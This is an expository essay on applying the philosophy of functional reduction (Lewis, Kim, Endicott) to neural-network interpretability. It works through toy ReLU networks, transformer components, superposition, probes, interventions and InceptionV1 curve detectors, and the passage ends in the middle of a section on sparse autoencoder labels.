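# Functional reduction in interpreting neural networks: from causal roles to realizers

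## How a neural network computes and how its parts are tested

Functional reduction explains a property in three steps, which the philosopher Jaegwon Kim set out for properties of the mind: define the property by its causal role (its causes and effects), find what fills that role, and explain how it does so. The same procedure applies to artificial neural networks. A researcher who has studied a network may say that it "detects curves" or "tracks whether two items match". Since the network contains only numbers and arithmetic, reducing such a claim means finding what in the weights makes it true and explaining why those weights do so. This requires knowing what the weights are, how they produce an output, and how researchers change a network's internal state to see what follows.

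### Weights, activations and neurons

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations. Its *weights* are numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes for each input. A *neuron* is a unit that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

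Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give an example with two neurons that compare a pair of numbers. Call the neurons A and B. Neuron A has weight 1 on the first number and −1 on the second, and B has the same weights the other way round:

A = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)  B = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

On the input (5, 3), A computes 5 − 3 = 2 and keeps it, while B computes −2 and ReLU turns that into 0. On (3, 5) the values swap. On (4, 4) both neurons are at 0. One more neuron, M, with a bias of 1 and a weight of −1 on each of A and B, turns the pair into a match detector for whole numbers:

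M = ReLU(1 − A − B)

M is 1 when the two numbers are equal and 0 when they differ. The network is small enough that we can state exactly how it tracks a match. Because x₁ and x₂ have weights of opposite sign, A and B are both zero only when the numbers are equal. The negative weights into M let either neuron switch M off.

Geiger and colleagues use A and B for a different purpose. They add a neuron that computes x₁ + x₂ and an output equal to half the sum of all three neurons. For positive inputs, this output is always the larger number. For example, on (5, 3), it is half of 2 + 0 + 8, or 5. A and B respond to their inputs in the same way here as in the match detector, and only their outgoing weights, and therefore their effects, differ. A list of the inputs that activate a neuron therefore leaves out its effects on the rest of the network.

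### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are *transformers*. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation as a series of additions to these vectors. Each token's position has a *residual stream*, which is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. In the paper's terms, a layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, and "writes" to it by adding its result. The stream does no processing of its own. Because each layer only adds to the stream, a late layer can use what a much earlier layer wrote. A last matrix then converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

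Two kinds of layer alternate along the stream. An *MLP layer* (for multilayer perceptron) is a set of neurons much like A and B that processes each token position separately. An attention layer consists of several *attention heads*, which work in parallel and move information from one position to another.

Each head has one set of weights that determines which positions it reads from (the query-key part) and another that determines what it moves (the output-value part). The query-key part multiplies the vector at the current position by one matrix to get a query, and the vector at each position the head may attend to by another matrix to get a key. Each position's score is the dot product of its key with the query (multiply the matching entries, then add), which is large when the two vectors point the same way. The softmax function converts the scores into positive fractions that add up to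 1. In the output-value part, a value matrix extracts content from each position, the head averages this content according to the fractions, and an output matrix writes the average into the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two parts are completely separable. The matrices enter the computation only as products, W_QᵀW_K for where to read and W_O W_V for what to move, so a researcher can study each product by itself.

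Both parts are easy to see in the induction head, a well-known type of head that Millière and Buckner (2024) discuss in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. In the text "the cat sat on the mat. The cat", the head's query-key part picks out "sat", the token that followed the earlier "cat". The output-value part then raises the probability of "sat" as the next token.

### Features as directions, and superposition

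A single neuron is an obvious place to look for a property that a network tracks, and in language models it is often the wrong one. The activations at one point in a network, taken together, are a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A property can correspond to any direction in that space, including directions that cut across many neurons. Word vectors supply a famous case, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, cite as a motivation: subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "king", add the one for "woman", and the result is close to "queen". On this view an activation vector h is a weighted sum,

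h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

where each w is the direction of one feature and each f is the strength with which that feature is present. A neuron in the next layer can pick a feature out in one step if its incoming weights line up with the feature's direction.

There is little reason to expect features in the residual stream to align with single coordinates, because the model would behave the same if the whole stream were rotated along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. But ReLU acts on each MLP neuron separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to align with single neurons, and in image classifiers some do.

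The stream also has far fewer dimensions than the network has neurons. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues (2021) calculate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, there are about 100 times as many neurons in earlier layers as there are stream dimensions to carry their outputs. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, but a network can store more features than that by letting their directions overlap, which is called *superposition*.

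Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a two-dimensional example with three features. Each feature's direction is an arrow of length 1, and the three arrows start from one point, 120° apart. The dot product of an arrow with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −½. Moving two units along arrow 1 stores feature 1 with the value 2. Taking the dot product of the resulting point with each arrow and applying ReLU reads all three features back.

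| Features present | Dot products with arrows 1, 2, 3 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1, value 2 | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 |
| Features 1 and 2, value 1 each | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| All three, value 1 each | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a single feature exactly, because all the interference is negative and ReLU sets it to zero. It recovers two features together at half strength. When all three are present equally, their arrows cancel, and no method of reading can distinguish the result from that of an input with no features present. Superposition is therefore useful when features are sparse, that is, when each is absent from most inputs.

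Training can find such arrangements unaided. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never kept more features than they had dimensions, however rare the features were. The pentagon is less clean than the three-spoked wheel because neighboring arrows are only 72° apart, so their overlap is positive. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), when two neighboring features are present, the reading along one of them is 1.31 instead of 1. Elhage and colleagues left open how much of this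 geometry carries over from toy networks to real ones.

Superposition would explain why so many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. But one cannot safely infer superposition from polysemantic neurons. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features at right angles, each on its own neuron, are rotated by 45°, both neurons respond to both features, yet the features' directions still do not overlap.

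### The many meanings of "feature"

Researchers use the word "feature" for several things, which causes much confusion. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that it sometimes refers to a part of the network, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes to a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers of mind call the first the *vehicle* of a representation and the second its *content*.

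Usage also varies within each sense. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) define a feature as any subspace of a network's representation space, whether or not anyone can interpret it. *Sparse autoencoders* are auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a long learned dictionary. Researchers who train them call the dictionary entries features, and the same entries can also be nodes in a circuit diagram. Elhage and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions of a feature as a property of the input. The first, any function of the input, seemed too broad because it would include "cat plus car". The second allowed only properties that humans understand, which seemed too strict because a network that predicts protein structure might rely on chemistry that nobody has yet described. They used a third definition, admittedly somewhat circular, in which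 a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to.

Functional reduction explains features in one sense by means of features in the other, so it has to keep the two senses separate. The simplest way is to use *feature* for a property of the input or of the computation that a network tracks internally and uses, and *realizer* for the part or pattern in the network that tracks it.

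### Why correlation is not enough

A standard way to look for activations that correlate with a property is to train a *probe*, a small separate classifier that predicts the property from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not whether the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond makes no use of it.

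A neuron can predict a network's output without influencing it. For example, we could add to the match detector a neuron A′ with the same incoming weights as A and an outgoing weight of zero. A′ would have the same value as A on every input, so it would predict the output equally well, but it would have no influence on the output. The two would vary together because the inputs determine both. Joshi and colleagues raise the same possibility for language models that refuse harmful requests. Activations at some layer may predict refusal very accurately only because an earlier state influences both the activations and the refusal.

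To tell A from A′, a researcher has to intervene. The simplest intervention is *ablation*, which means removing or neutralizing a part and observing what changes. Setting A′ to zero changes nothing. Setting A to zero makes the network report a match on (5, 3), while its answers on (3, 5) and (4, 4) stay correct. The errors occur only on inputs whose first number is larger, which is good evidence about what A does, and better evidence than an overall drop in accuracy would be. However, A is also zero whenever the first number is not larger, so this ablation replaces one signal with another instead of removing the signal. When many features in a large network share the same neurons, disabling one neuron disturbs all of those features, so the damage is hard to attribute.

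Researchers can also test what a state does by increasing its activation. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe how Templeton and colleagues studied a dictionary entry for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The entry was active for mentions of the bridge in many languages and for pictures of it, and it reached its highest values only when the bridge was present. These observations established only a correlation. The researchers then fixed the entry at ten times its normal maximum, and the model, asked about its physical form, answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The entry therefore affects the model's output, and the effect matches what the entry responds to. But the entry never reaches ten times its maximum in ordinary use, so the network's behavior at that level may be a poor guide to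 what the state does at normal values.

An *interchange intervention* avoids such extremes by using values that the network itself produces. Geiger and colleagues define it as running the network on a base input while setting chosen internal states to the values they have on a different input, the source. If the base is (4, 4) and the source is (5, 3), A is set to 2, its value on the source. This gives M = ReLU(1 − 2 − 0) = 0, so the network no longer indicates a match. If the source is (9, 9) instead, A's value is 0 and nothing changes, as expected if A tracks the difference between the numbers regardless of their size. The method can therefore also test predictions that an intervention will change nothing.

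In language models, this procedure is often called activation patching. Millière and Buckner describe a typical case in which researchers run a model on "The capital of France is" and save its activations. They then run it on "The capital of Germany is", replacing one component's activations with the saved ones. If the probability of "Paris" rises sharply, that component contains information about the answer and the model uses it. This result is established only for the prompts tested, and other components may do the same work.

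### Circuits

Tests like these are routine in *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to understand the computations inside trained networks well enough to predict or change their behavior. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two approaches. Some researchers split a network into parts and ask what role each part has. Others start from a role, usually a human concept, and look for the parts that fill it. Functional reduction takes the second approach, and then requires an explanation of how the parts fill the role.

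This research usually produces a *circuit*. Researchers draw the network as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) defines a circuit as a sparse subgraph responsible for a given behavior. In the match detector, A, B, M and their connections form the circuit, and A′ lies outside it. In a language model, researchers may choose attention heads, whole MLP layers, single neurons or dictionary entries as nodes. Sharkey and colleagues argue that networks do not naturally divide into neurons, heads and layers. This is one motive for parameter decomposition, which splits the weights into simpler parts.

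## The three steps of functional reduction

### From two steps to three

Functional reduction began as an account of how pain, belief and other states of mind relate to states of the brain. Lewis (1966), in *An Argument for the Identity Theory*, introduced what became its first two steps with the example of a bicycle lock. A combination lock is unlocked when it is in the state that typically results from setting the combination and typically causes the lock to open at a gentle pull. We can know this without knowing what is inside the lock. Suppose we take the lock apart and find a row of slotted discs. Setting the combination lines up the slots, which lets a gentle pull open the lock. The alignment of the slots has exactly the causes and effects we used to pick out the unlocked state. Lewis concludes that in locks of this kind, the unlocked state is the alignment of the slots.

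The argument about experience has the same form. A state is an experience of a certain kind because of its typical causes and effects. If physics can in principle explain every physical event, including winces and groans, then some physical state must have those causes and effects, and the only plausible candidates are neural states. Earlier defenders of the view that experiences are brain states had mostly recommended it for its simplicity, whereas Lewis derives it from these premises.

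Levine (1993), in *On Leaving Out What It's Like*, described explanatory reduction as having two stages. The first, which is mostly conceptual, is to work the concept of a property "into shape" by identifying a causal role. The second is to discover empirically which mechanisms fill that role. Levine's standard of success is that, given the lower-level facts, we should be unable to conceive of the higher-level facts turning out differently. The boiling of water meets this standard. As water heats up, the pressure of the molecules escaping from the liquid rises, and when it equals atmospheric pressure, large bubbles form and burst at the surface. Someone who understood this in full detail could not coherently imagine H₂O failing to boil at 212°F at sea level while the rest of chemistry stayed the same. Levine aimed to show that conscious experience does not meet the standard, because our concept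 of what it is like to see red includes more than a causal role. Whether or not Levine is right about experience, the method is limited, because its first step fails for any property that cannot be defined by its causes and effects.

Jaegwon Kim's book *Mind in a Physical World* (1998) had the same two steps. Endicott (2023), in *Functional Reduction with a Third Step*, credits the third to Kim's later book *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005), but Kim (1999), in *Making Sense of Emergence*, had already set out all three. Kim's example in both places is the gene:

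1. Define the property by its causal role. To be a gene is to be a mechanism that encodes and transmits genetic information.
2. Find the realizers, which are the things that perform this task. In organisms on Earth, they are DNA molecules.
3. Find a theory that explains how the realizers manage to perform the task. For DNA, molecular biology supplies it.

The definition in the first step follows a general schema. Let M be the property to be reduced (no relation to the neuron M in the match detector):

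Having M = having some property P such that P performs causal task C.

In the 1999 version, the task is specified by the conditions that cause a thing to have P and the effects that having P causes. Either the list of conditions or the list of effects may be empty. P must come from a lower-level domain chosen in advance, which Kim calls the reduction base. For a neural network, the base would consist of weights, activations and the arithmetic that connects them. Kim adds that the first step requires deciding which of M's known causes and effects define it and which are just further facts about it.

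The first two steps already yield an explanation of a sort. Kim's illustration uses C-fibers, a type of nerve fiber that philosophers treat as a stand-in for whatever neural state goes with pain:

- To be in pain is to be in a state that tissue damage causes and that causes winces and groans.
- In humans, tissue damage causes C-fiber stimulation, which causes winces and groans.
- Jones's C-fibers are undergoing stimulation.
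- Therefore, Jones is in pain.

The conclusion follows, and the premises give a reason why Jones is in pain. But the second premise is a surprising fact about nerve fibers that the argument doesn't explain. The third step is meant to explain it. Kim spent little time on this step and left the details to the relevant sciences.

### Is the property identical to its realizer?

Philosophers read the definition schema in two ways. On the first reading, M is whichever property performs the task, so M = P, and being unlocked is having aligned slots. On the second, M is the property of having some property that performs the task. This is a *second-order* property, one whose definition generalizes over other properties, and it differs from P because a thing could have it through a property other than P. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* calls the first view realizer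 functionalism and the second role functionalism. Endicott calls them reduction to the physical and reduction to the functional, and counts both as reductions because even the second replaces an unexplained property with one that has an explicit causal definition.

Lewis accepted the identity but limited it to the state of pain, which is whatever state occupies the role. The attribute we ascribe to people when we say they are in pain is instead that of being in whatever state occupies the role. In his comparison, blue is the color of his socks, but "blue" does not mean "having the color of Lewis's socks."

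Kim also accepted the identity, for a more radical reason. Kim held that "the property of having property Q" is just a longer way of saying Q, so there is no second-order property for M to be. David (1997), in *Kim's Functionalism*, explains the disagreement using jade, a name that covers two chemically different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. A role functionalist counts jadeite, nephrite, and the functional kind jade that they both realize as three kinds, while Kim counts only the two minerals and a concept that applies to both. By the same reasoning, there is no property of pain in general, only a concept that picks out different states in different species. David describes this as a reductionism with some elimination mixed in.

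The choice matters when we compare networks. If two networks detect when their inputs are equal using quite different weights, they share a property on the second-order reading, but on Kim's reading they only fall under the same concept. Within a single network, the choice makes little practical difference. A researcher has to find the same realizer and explain the same causes and effects either way, and Endicott's argument about the third step applies to both readings.

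### Nagel's bridge laws and Cummins's functional analysis

For much of the twentieth century, "reduction" meant something else. In the model that the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel developed, one theory reduces to another when its laws follow logically from the laws of the other. If the theories use different vocabularies, the derivation also needs *bridge laws* that connect their terms. Lorenzetti (2024), in *The Justification Gap Problem for Theory Reduction*, gives a simplified version of the standard example. The law of gases relates pressure, volume and temperature, and statistical mechanics has a law about the mean kinetic energy of the molecules, ⟨E⟩:

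PV = kT  PV = ⅔⟨E⟩

A bridge law that links temperature to mean kinetic energy lets us derive the first equation from the second, up to a constant.

Kim objects that the bridge law is just what we wanted to understand. Even given a law that pain occurs whenever C-fibers are active, we still do not know why pain occurs rather than an itch. Kim (2000), in *L'émergence, les modèles de réduction et le mental*, adds that bridge laws would be plentiful even if the mind were not physical. If, as Leibniz held, mind and body ran in parallel without affecting each other, reliable laws would still connect them, and a Nagel-style reduction of psychology would succeed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nagel also required the bridge laws to be well established and the reducing theory to help improve the reduced one. But neither condition requires the lower-level state to do anything.

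The idle neuron A′ in the match detector shows why this matters for neural networks. On every input, A′ is above zero if and only if the first number is larger than the second. This is as good a bridge law as the corresponding one for A, yet A′ has no influence on the output. A probe that predicts a property perfectly gives us only a bridge law of this sort. If the definition of the property includes its effects, A′ does not realize it.

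Lorenzetti argues that Nagel's model needs supplementing in the same way. We cannot check directly that temperature is mean kinetic energy, and accepting this bridge law merely because it makes the derivation work would be ad hoc. The law is justified because the two quantities stand in the same relations to pressure and volume, and so play the same role. On this view, Nagel's reductions are a special case of functional reduction.

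Functional analysis, which Robert Cummins introduced in the 1970s, breaks down a capacity of a whole system into simpler capacities of its parts. Endicott points out that philosophers use "functionalism" for this as well as for the theories of Lewis and Kim, which obscures how different they are. In Lewis's example, role and realizer belong to the same object, since the same lock is unlocked and has its slots aligned. An analysis of Cummins's kind instead explains the lock's capacity to open at a pull by the properties of its discs, none of which has that capacity itself.

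A functional analysis can also stay within one science. Neurobiologists can explain how neurons pass on signals by describing receptors and ions, without mentioning psychology. But a functional reduction has to connect two vocabularies, because its first step takes a property from one and its second step finds a realizer in the other. Endicott proposes combining the approaches, with an analysis into parts as the third step.

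### The three steps in a small network

A network simple enough to work through by hand appears in Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. It performs a task that psychologists give to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs agree, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The network receives four numbers, x₁ to x₄, and has two layers of four neurons and a single output neuron. The first layer compares the members of each pair:

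h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)  h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄)  h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

The second layer combines the results:

g₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)  g₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)
g₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂)  g₄ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄)

The output is

y = ReLU(g₁ + g₂ − 0.99g₃ − 0.99g₄).

If y is 0, the pairs agree, and if y is above 0, they disagree.

The first step is to specify the causal role of the property being reduced, which here is registering whether x₁ and x₂ are equal. The inputs must cause some internal state of the network to take one value when x₁ and x₂ are equal and another when they differ, whatever x₃ and x₄ are. If x₃ and x₄ are equal, the "equal" value must make y zero and the "different" value must make it positive. If x₃ and x₄ differ, these effects must be reversed.

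**Step 2: the realizer.** The neurons h₁ and h₂, with incoming weights of 1 and −1, fill this role. They are the same as neurons A and B in the match detector. The "equal" value is the state where both are at zero, and the "different" value is any state where one is above zero. Neither neuron is enough alone. On the inputs 3 and 5, for example, h₁ is at zero although the numbers differ.

**Step 3: the explanation.** The quantities x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ differ only in sign, so, as in the match detector, both neurons are at zero exactly when the inputs are equal. When the inputs differ, one neuron is above zero by the size of the difference. The other pair has no influence because the weights from x₃ and x₄ to these neurons are zero, which completes the explanation of the causes.

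To account for the effects, write a for h₁ + h₂, which equals |x₁ − x₂|, and b for h₃ + h₄, which equals |x₃ − x₄|. Of g₁ and g₂, one is zero and the other is the gap between a and b, so their sum is |a − b|. The sum of g₃ and g₄ is a + b. The output is therefore

y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b)).

With inputs of 0 and 1, there are four cases:

| Example input | a | b | \|a − b\| − 0.99(a + b) | y | Pairs |
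|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | agree (both match) |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | agree (both differ) |
| 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | disagree |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | disagree |

When only one pair differs, |a − b| and a + b are equal, so subtracting 99% of a + b from |a − b| leaves a small positive remainder. When both pairs differ, a + b is larger than |a − b|, so the result is negative and ReLU sets it to zero. The last two weights must be negative because, if they were +0.99, two differing pairs would give an output of 1.98 and the network would treat them as disagreeing.

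An interchange intervention confirms that h₁ and h₂ have the effects in the role. On the input (0, 0, 1, 1), y is 0. Replacing h₁ and h₂ with their values from (1, 0, 1, 1), which are 1 and 0, raises y to 0.01. On (0, 0, 0, 1), y is 0.01, and the same replacement lowers it to 0. The role requires these opposite effects. Geiger and colleagues use causal abstraction, a general form of this comparison, to show that the network implements a circuit of three logic gates, each of which checks whether its two inputs are equal.

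The algebra also reveals an error that no test with zeros and ones could. The network is always right on those inputs, but it can go wrong on other numbers. If both pairs differ, y should be 0. Yet if a is the larger difference, the formula gives a positive output whenever a − b is greater than 0.99(a + b), that is, when a is more than 199 times b. On the input (200, 0, 1, 0), for instance, a is 200 and b is 1, so y is 199 − 198.99 = 0.01, and the network wrongly treats the pairs as disagreeing. The neurons h₁ and h₂ are still correct on this input, since one of them is above zero, so we can trace the error to the value 0.99 in the last layer.

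The explanation also matters for describing the realizer. Geiger and colleagues read the state of the first pair by checking whether h₁ and h₂ have the same value. On every possible input, they do so only when both are zero. If we set both neurons to 3, which no input can do, the first pair still counts as equal by this criterion. But a is now 6, and the later layers respond as they would to two numbers that differ by 6. Geiger and colleagues avoid this problem by restricting their claim to values that arise from actual inputs. The third step shows that the restriction is necessary because the second layer receives only the sum of the two neurons.

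### Why the third step needs parts

In the small network, the explanation in step 3 was about single neurons and weights, none of which registers equality by itself. Endicott argues that this holds in general and that only an explanation in terms of parts can complete a functional reduction. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. It is not a brute fact that a realizer occupies its role, so something has to explain it.
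2. Applying the scheme of role and occupant a second time, to the realizer itself, does not explain it.
3. Citing the identity of M and P does not explain it either, because that would be circular.
4. Therefore, the explanation has to come from the parts of the object that has P, and from the properties of those parts.

One might doubt the first premise because the argument about Jones's pain was already a good explanation. The third step would then be a separate task, that of explaining one of the reasons the argument gave. Endicott does not mind if we classify it that way, but insists that someone has to do it. The first two steps allow that it might be an inexplicable fact that DNA transmits genetic information. Anyone who thinks that the facts of biology and psychology ultimately depend on physics has to deny that there are such inexplicable facts. In an artificial network, the premise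 needs no support from physicalism. The weights and the rules of arithmetic determine every activation, so the fact that something occupies the role always follows from something else, even if nobody has worked out how.

Endicott also includes the third step because scientists often need it to establish the second. People discovered that H₂O is water partly by finding out why it evaporates when heated and expands when frozen. This reason is weaker for networks, because researchers can intervene on activations directly. The interchange intervention above showed, without any algebra, that h₁ and h₂ affect the output in the right way. We can know that a state occupies a role without knowing why, but then we have no assurance about inputs we have not tried, such as (200, 0, 1, 0).

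For the second premise, Endicott imagines a machine with robotic arms and a second machine inside that moves them. The second machine does this by containing a third machine that moves them, and so on. However often we repeat this explanation, we never learn whether the arms move by springs or by electrical signals. Similarly, when a network runs on a computer chip, some pattern of voltages has the same causes and effects as the activations h₁ and h₂, but pointing to that pattern does not explain why equal inputs lead to zeros.

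The premise is true in part because Endicott states it narrowly. The philosopher William Lycan had described nature as a hierarchy in which every occupant of a role is itself a system of smaller parts with their own roles, as a cell is a system of membrane, nucleus and mitochondria. If the new roles belong to the separate parts, repeating the scheme is quite informative. Endicott excludes this case by requiring that each new occupant belong to the same whole as the one before. This restriction is fair because, without it, the repetition would be an explanation by parts and would support the conclusion.

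Whether the third premise holds depends on how one arrives at the identity. Lewis and Kim derive M = P from the definition of M and the fact that P occupies the role, so they would be arguing in a circle if they used M = P to explain why P occupies the role. Some philosophers, such as Christopher Hill, avoid the circle by postulating the identity independently, as the best explanation of why pain and a certain brain state always occur together. Endicott replies that such explanations may still rely on background beliefs about parts. "Because Clark Kent is Superman" explains why a bullet bounced off Clark Kent only to people who already believe that Superman's body is made of unusual material. It would explain nothing to someone who took "Superman" to be a nickname for the building's superintendent. The example is persuasive, but Endicott claims only that some explanations by identity work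 this way. An independently postulated identity therefore remains possible, though it would be an alternative to functional reduction rather than a way of completing it. It would not help much with the small network, because if someone told us that registering equality just is having h₁ and h₂ both at zero, we would still want to know why equal inputs make them both zero.

The conclusion does not strictly follow from the three premises. Endicott rules out two rival explanations, both of which use only the first two steps, and there might be others. The positive case for the conclusion comes from scientific practice. Water expands when it freezes because hydrogen bonds hold the molecules of ice in an open arrangement, which partly collapses when heat breaks some of the bonds. A region of the brain passes on signals because transmitter molecules open channels in its neurons, sodium ions rush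 in, and the change in charge travels down each cell until the cell releases its own transmitters. In both cases, the explanation cites properties of parts that do not themselves have the role. A hydrogen bond, for example, does not expand on freezing. Endicott therefore calls the resulting picture "less reductive" than Kim's. M may be identical to P, but P is not identical to any property of the parts that explain it. Lewis could hardly object, since he assumed in his 1966 paper that science explains each physical phenomenon by the phenomena that compose it.

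Endicott's definition requires that M and P belong to one object and that the explanation cite that object's parts, but it is hard to say which object this should be. If the object is the pair of neurons h₁ and h₂, their incoming weights and the ReLU function explain why they respond as they do, but this covers only the causes in the role. The effects depend on the second layer and the output weights, which are not parts of the pair. In an earlier example, two neurons with the same incoming weights as h₁ and h₂ helped compute the larger of two numbers because their outgoing weights were different.

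Endicott faces a similar problem with water. The philosopher David Papineau had suggested that chemistry could explain why H₂O is colorless, odorless and tasteless. But water is clear in a glass and blue in the ocean, and its taste depends on the taster, so Endicott switches to the simpler example of freezing. We cannot do the same with neural networks, because a state's effects on the rest of the network are part of the role that defines the feature.

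The solution is to treat the whole network as the object that has the property, and to distinguish two senses of "realizer". The *core realizer* is the internal state that varies with the feature, in this case the activations of h₁ and h₂. The *total realizer* is that state together with the weights that give it its causes and effects. Here those weights include the four incoming weights of 1 and −1 and the weights of the later layers, including the two −0.99 weights that limit the range of inputs on which the network is correct.

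## Defining a feature by its causal role

The role of registering equality took only a few sentences to write, because the small network had a known task and only a handful of weights. A trained network comes with no such specification, so the researcher has to write one. Kim's schema asks only what causes a state and what the state causes. For a feature of a trained network, a usable role states five things:

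- the upstream causes, meaning the inputs or earlier states that raise or lower the activation
- the downstream effects on later states and on the output
- the relations to other features
- the range of inputs on which all this holds
- the amount of error the definition tolerates

### A weak role and a strong role

The best-known worked example is a family of curve detectors in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. A weak role for one of them would be "an internal state that fires on curves". This role specifies one kind of cause and no effects. Kim's schema allows that, but too many states qualify. InceptionV1's units for circles, spirals and S-shapes also respond to curves. An idle copy of a curve detector, like A′ in the match detector, would qualify too.

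Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, reported enough about these detectors for us to write a much stronger role:

| Part of the role | Strong role for a curve at one orientation |
|---|---|
| Causes | A curved line or boundary at this orientation, with a radius of about 60 pixels, raises the activation. Straight lines and sharp corners have little effect, and curves of the opposite orientation lower it. |
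| Effects | A higher activation helps to activate later units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature. |
| Relations | As a curve rotates, this activation fades and the one for the next orientation rises. Together, the family covers all 360 degrees. |
| Range | Photographs from ImageNet, a large labeled collection, and computer-drawn curves on various backgrounds. |
| Tolerated error | Other images may activate the state, but only rarely or weakly. |

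The strong role implies predictions that the weak one does not. For example, ablating the state should weaken the circle units' response to circles. The strong role is also harder to fill, and a stricter version would replace "rarely" with a number.

Writing the table required choosing which facts define the feature. The detectors also respond slightly to lines perpendicular to the curve, and they respond more strongly when the two sides of a curve differ in color. The table omits both facts, so they count as further facts about the realizer. If the table included the color effect, a state that detected curves equally well regardless of color would not occupy the role. The table also does not specify that the realizer is a neuron, because finding the realizer is the second step.

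### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

In 2020, researchers disagreed about whether neurons in image networks track properties that people can name. Skeptics thought the networks relied mainly on textures or on patterns too subtle for people to see, and that others had misinterpreted the supposed ear and face detectors. *Curve Detectors*, a companion article to *Zoom In*, presents curves as a good test case because they are only slightly more complex than edges, which most researchers agreed networks detect, and because artificial curves are easy to generate.

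Olah and colleagues first looked for what causes a detector to respond by optimizing an image to activate it as strongly as possible. The resulting image contained curves. Everything in such an image is there because it raised the activation, so this establishes that curves cause the response. But the method could miss a second cause, so they also examined the ImageNet photographs that activated each detector. The strongest activations came from curves at the expected orientation, and moderate ones came from imperfect or slightly rotated curves. They also used drawn curves to vary orientation, curvature and background systematically. When they rotated photographs that activated one detector, its response faded and the next detector in the family began to respond.

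Olah and colleagues then looked at the weights. Each cruder curve detector in an earlier layer feeds into a curve detector through a 5-by-5 grid of weights. If the two detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve and the weights around them are zero or slightly negative, so the later detector responds when short pieces of curve lie along the right path. If they have opposite orientations, the weights along the path are negative. The researchers saw no sign of a second cause in the weights, although they did not understand the purpose of many small weights. The grids are slightly simplified, because they merge two steps and ignore a ReLU between them.

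To check the effects, the researchers followed the detectors' outgoing weights to units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, which used the detectors as expected. This supports the effects in the table but does not show how much the detectors matter to the network's final classifications.

The last test was to build curve detectors from the explanation alone. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set a network's weights by hand, without training it or copying InceptionV1. Its neurons responded to drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations approximately as the trained ones did. This is strong evidence that the explanation is roughly right about the causes, because a network built from a seriously mistaken explanation would probably have failed. But the hand-set network was not robust to color and texture. Its neurons therefore have approximately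 the causes the role specifies when the inputs are drawn curves, but probably not when they are photographs.

Later work changed the view of what realizes such features. *Zoom In* had proposed that neurons, or in some cases other directions, are typically understandable, but it also reported exceptions. One neuron responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In another case, a single neuron detected cars, but the next layer spread the car feature over neurons that mainly detected dogs. As models grew, according to Williams and colleagues, researchers came to doubt the simple match between neurons and features, and many now look for overlapping directions instead. It is therefore a favorable case when single neurons realize a feature as neatly as the curve detectors do. The strong role need not change, because it would apply equally to a direction.

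### Labels drawn from inputs and from effects

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary has many thousands of entries, too many to study each one as closely as Olah and colleagues studied curve detectors. The usual shortcut is to collect the texts that activate an entry most strongly and have a language model briefly label the entry based on them. The label describes some of the causes of the entry's activation in one dataset, but none of its effects.

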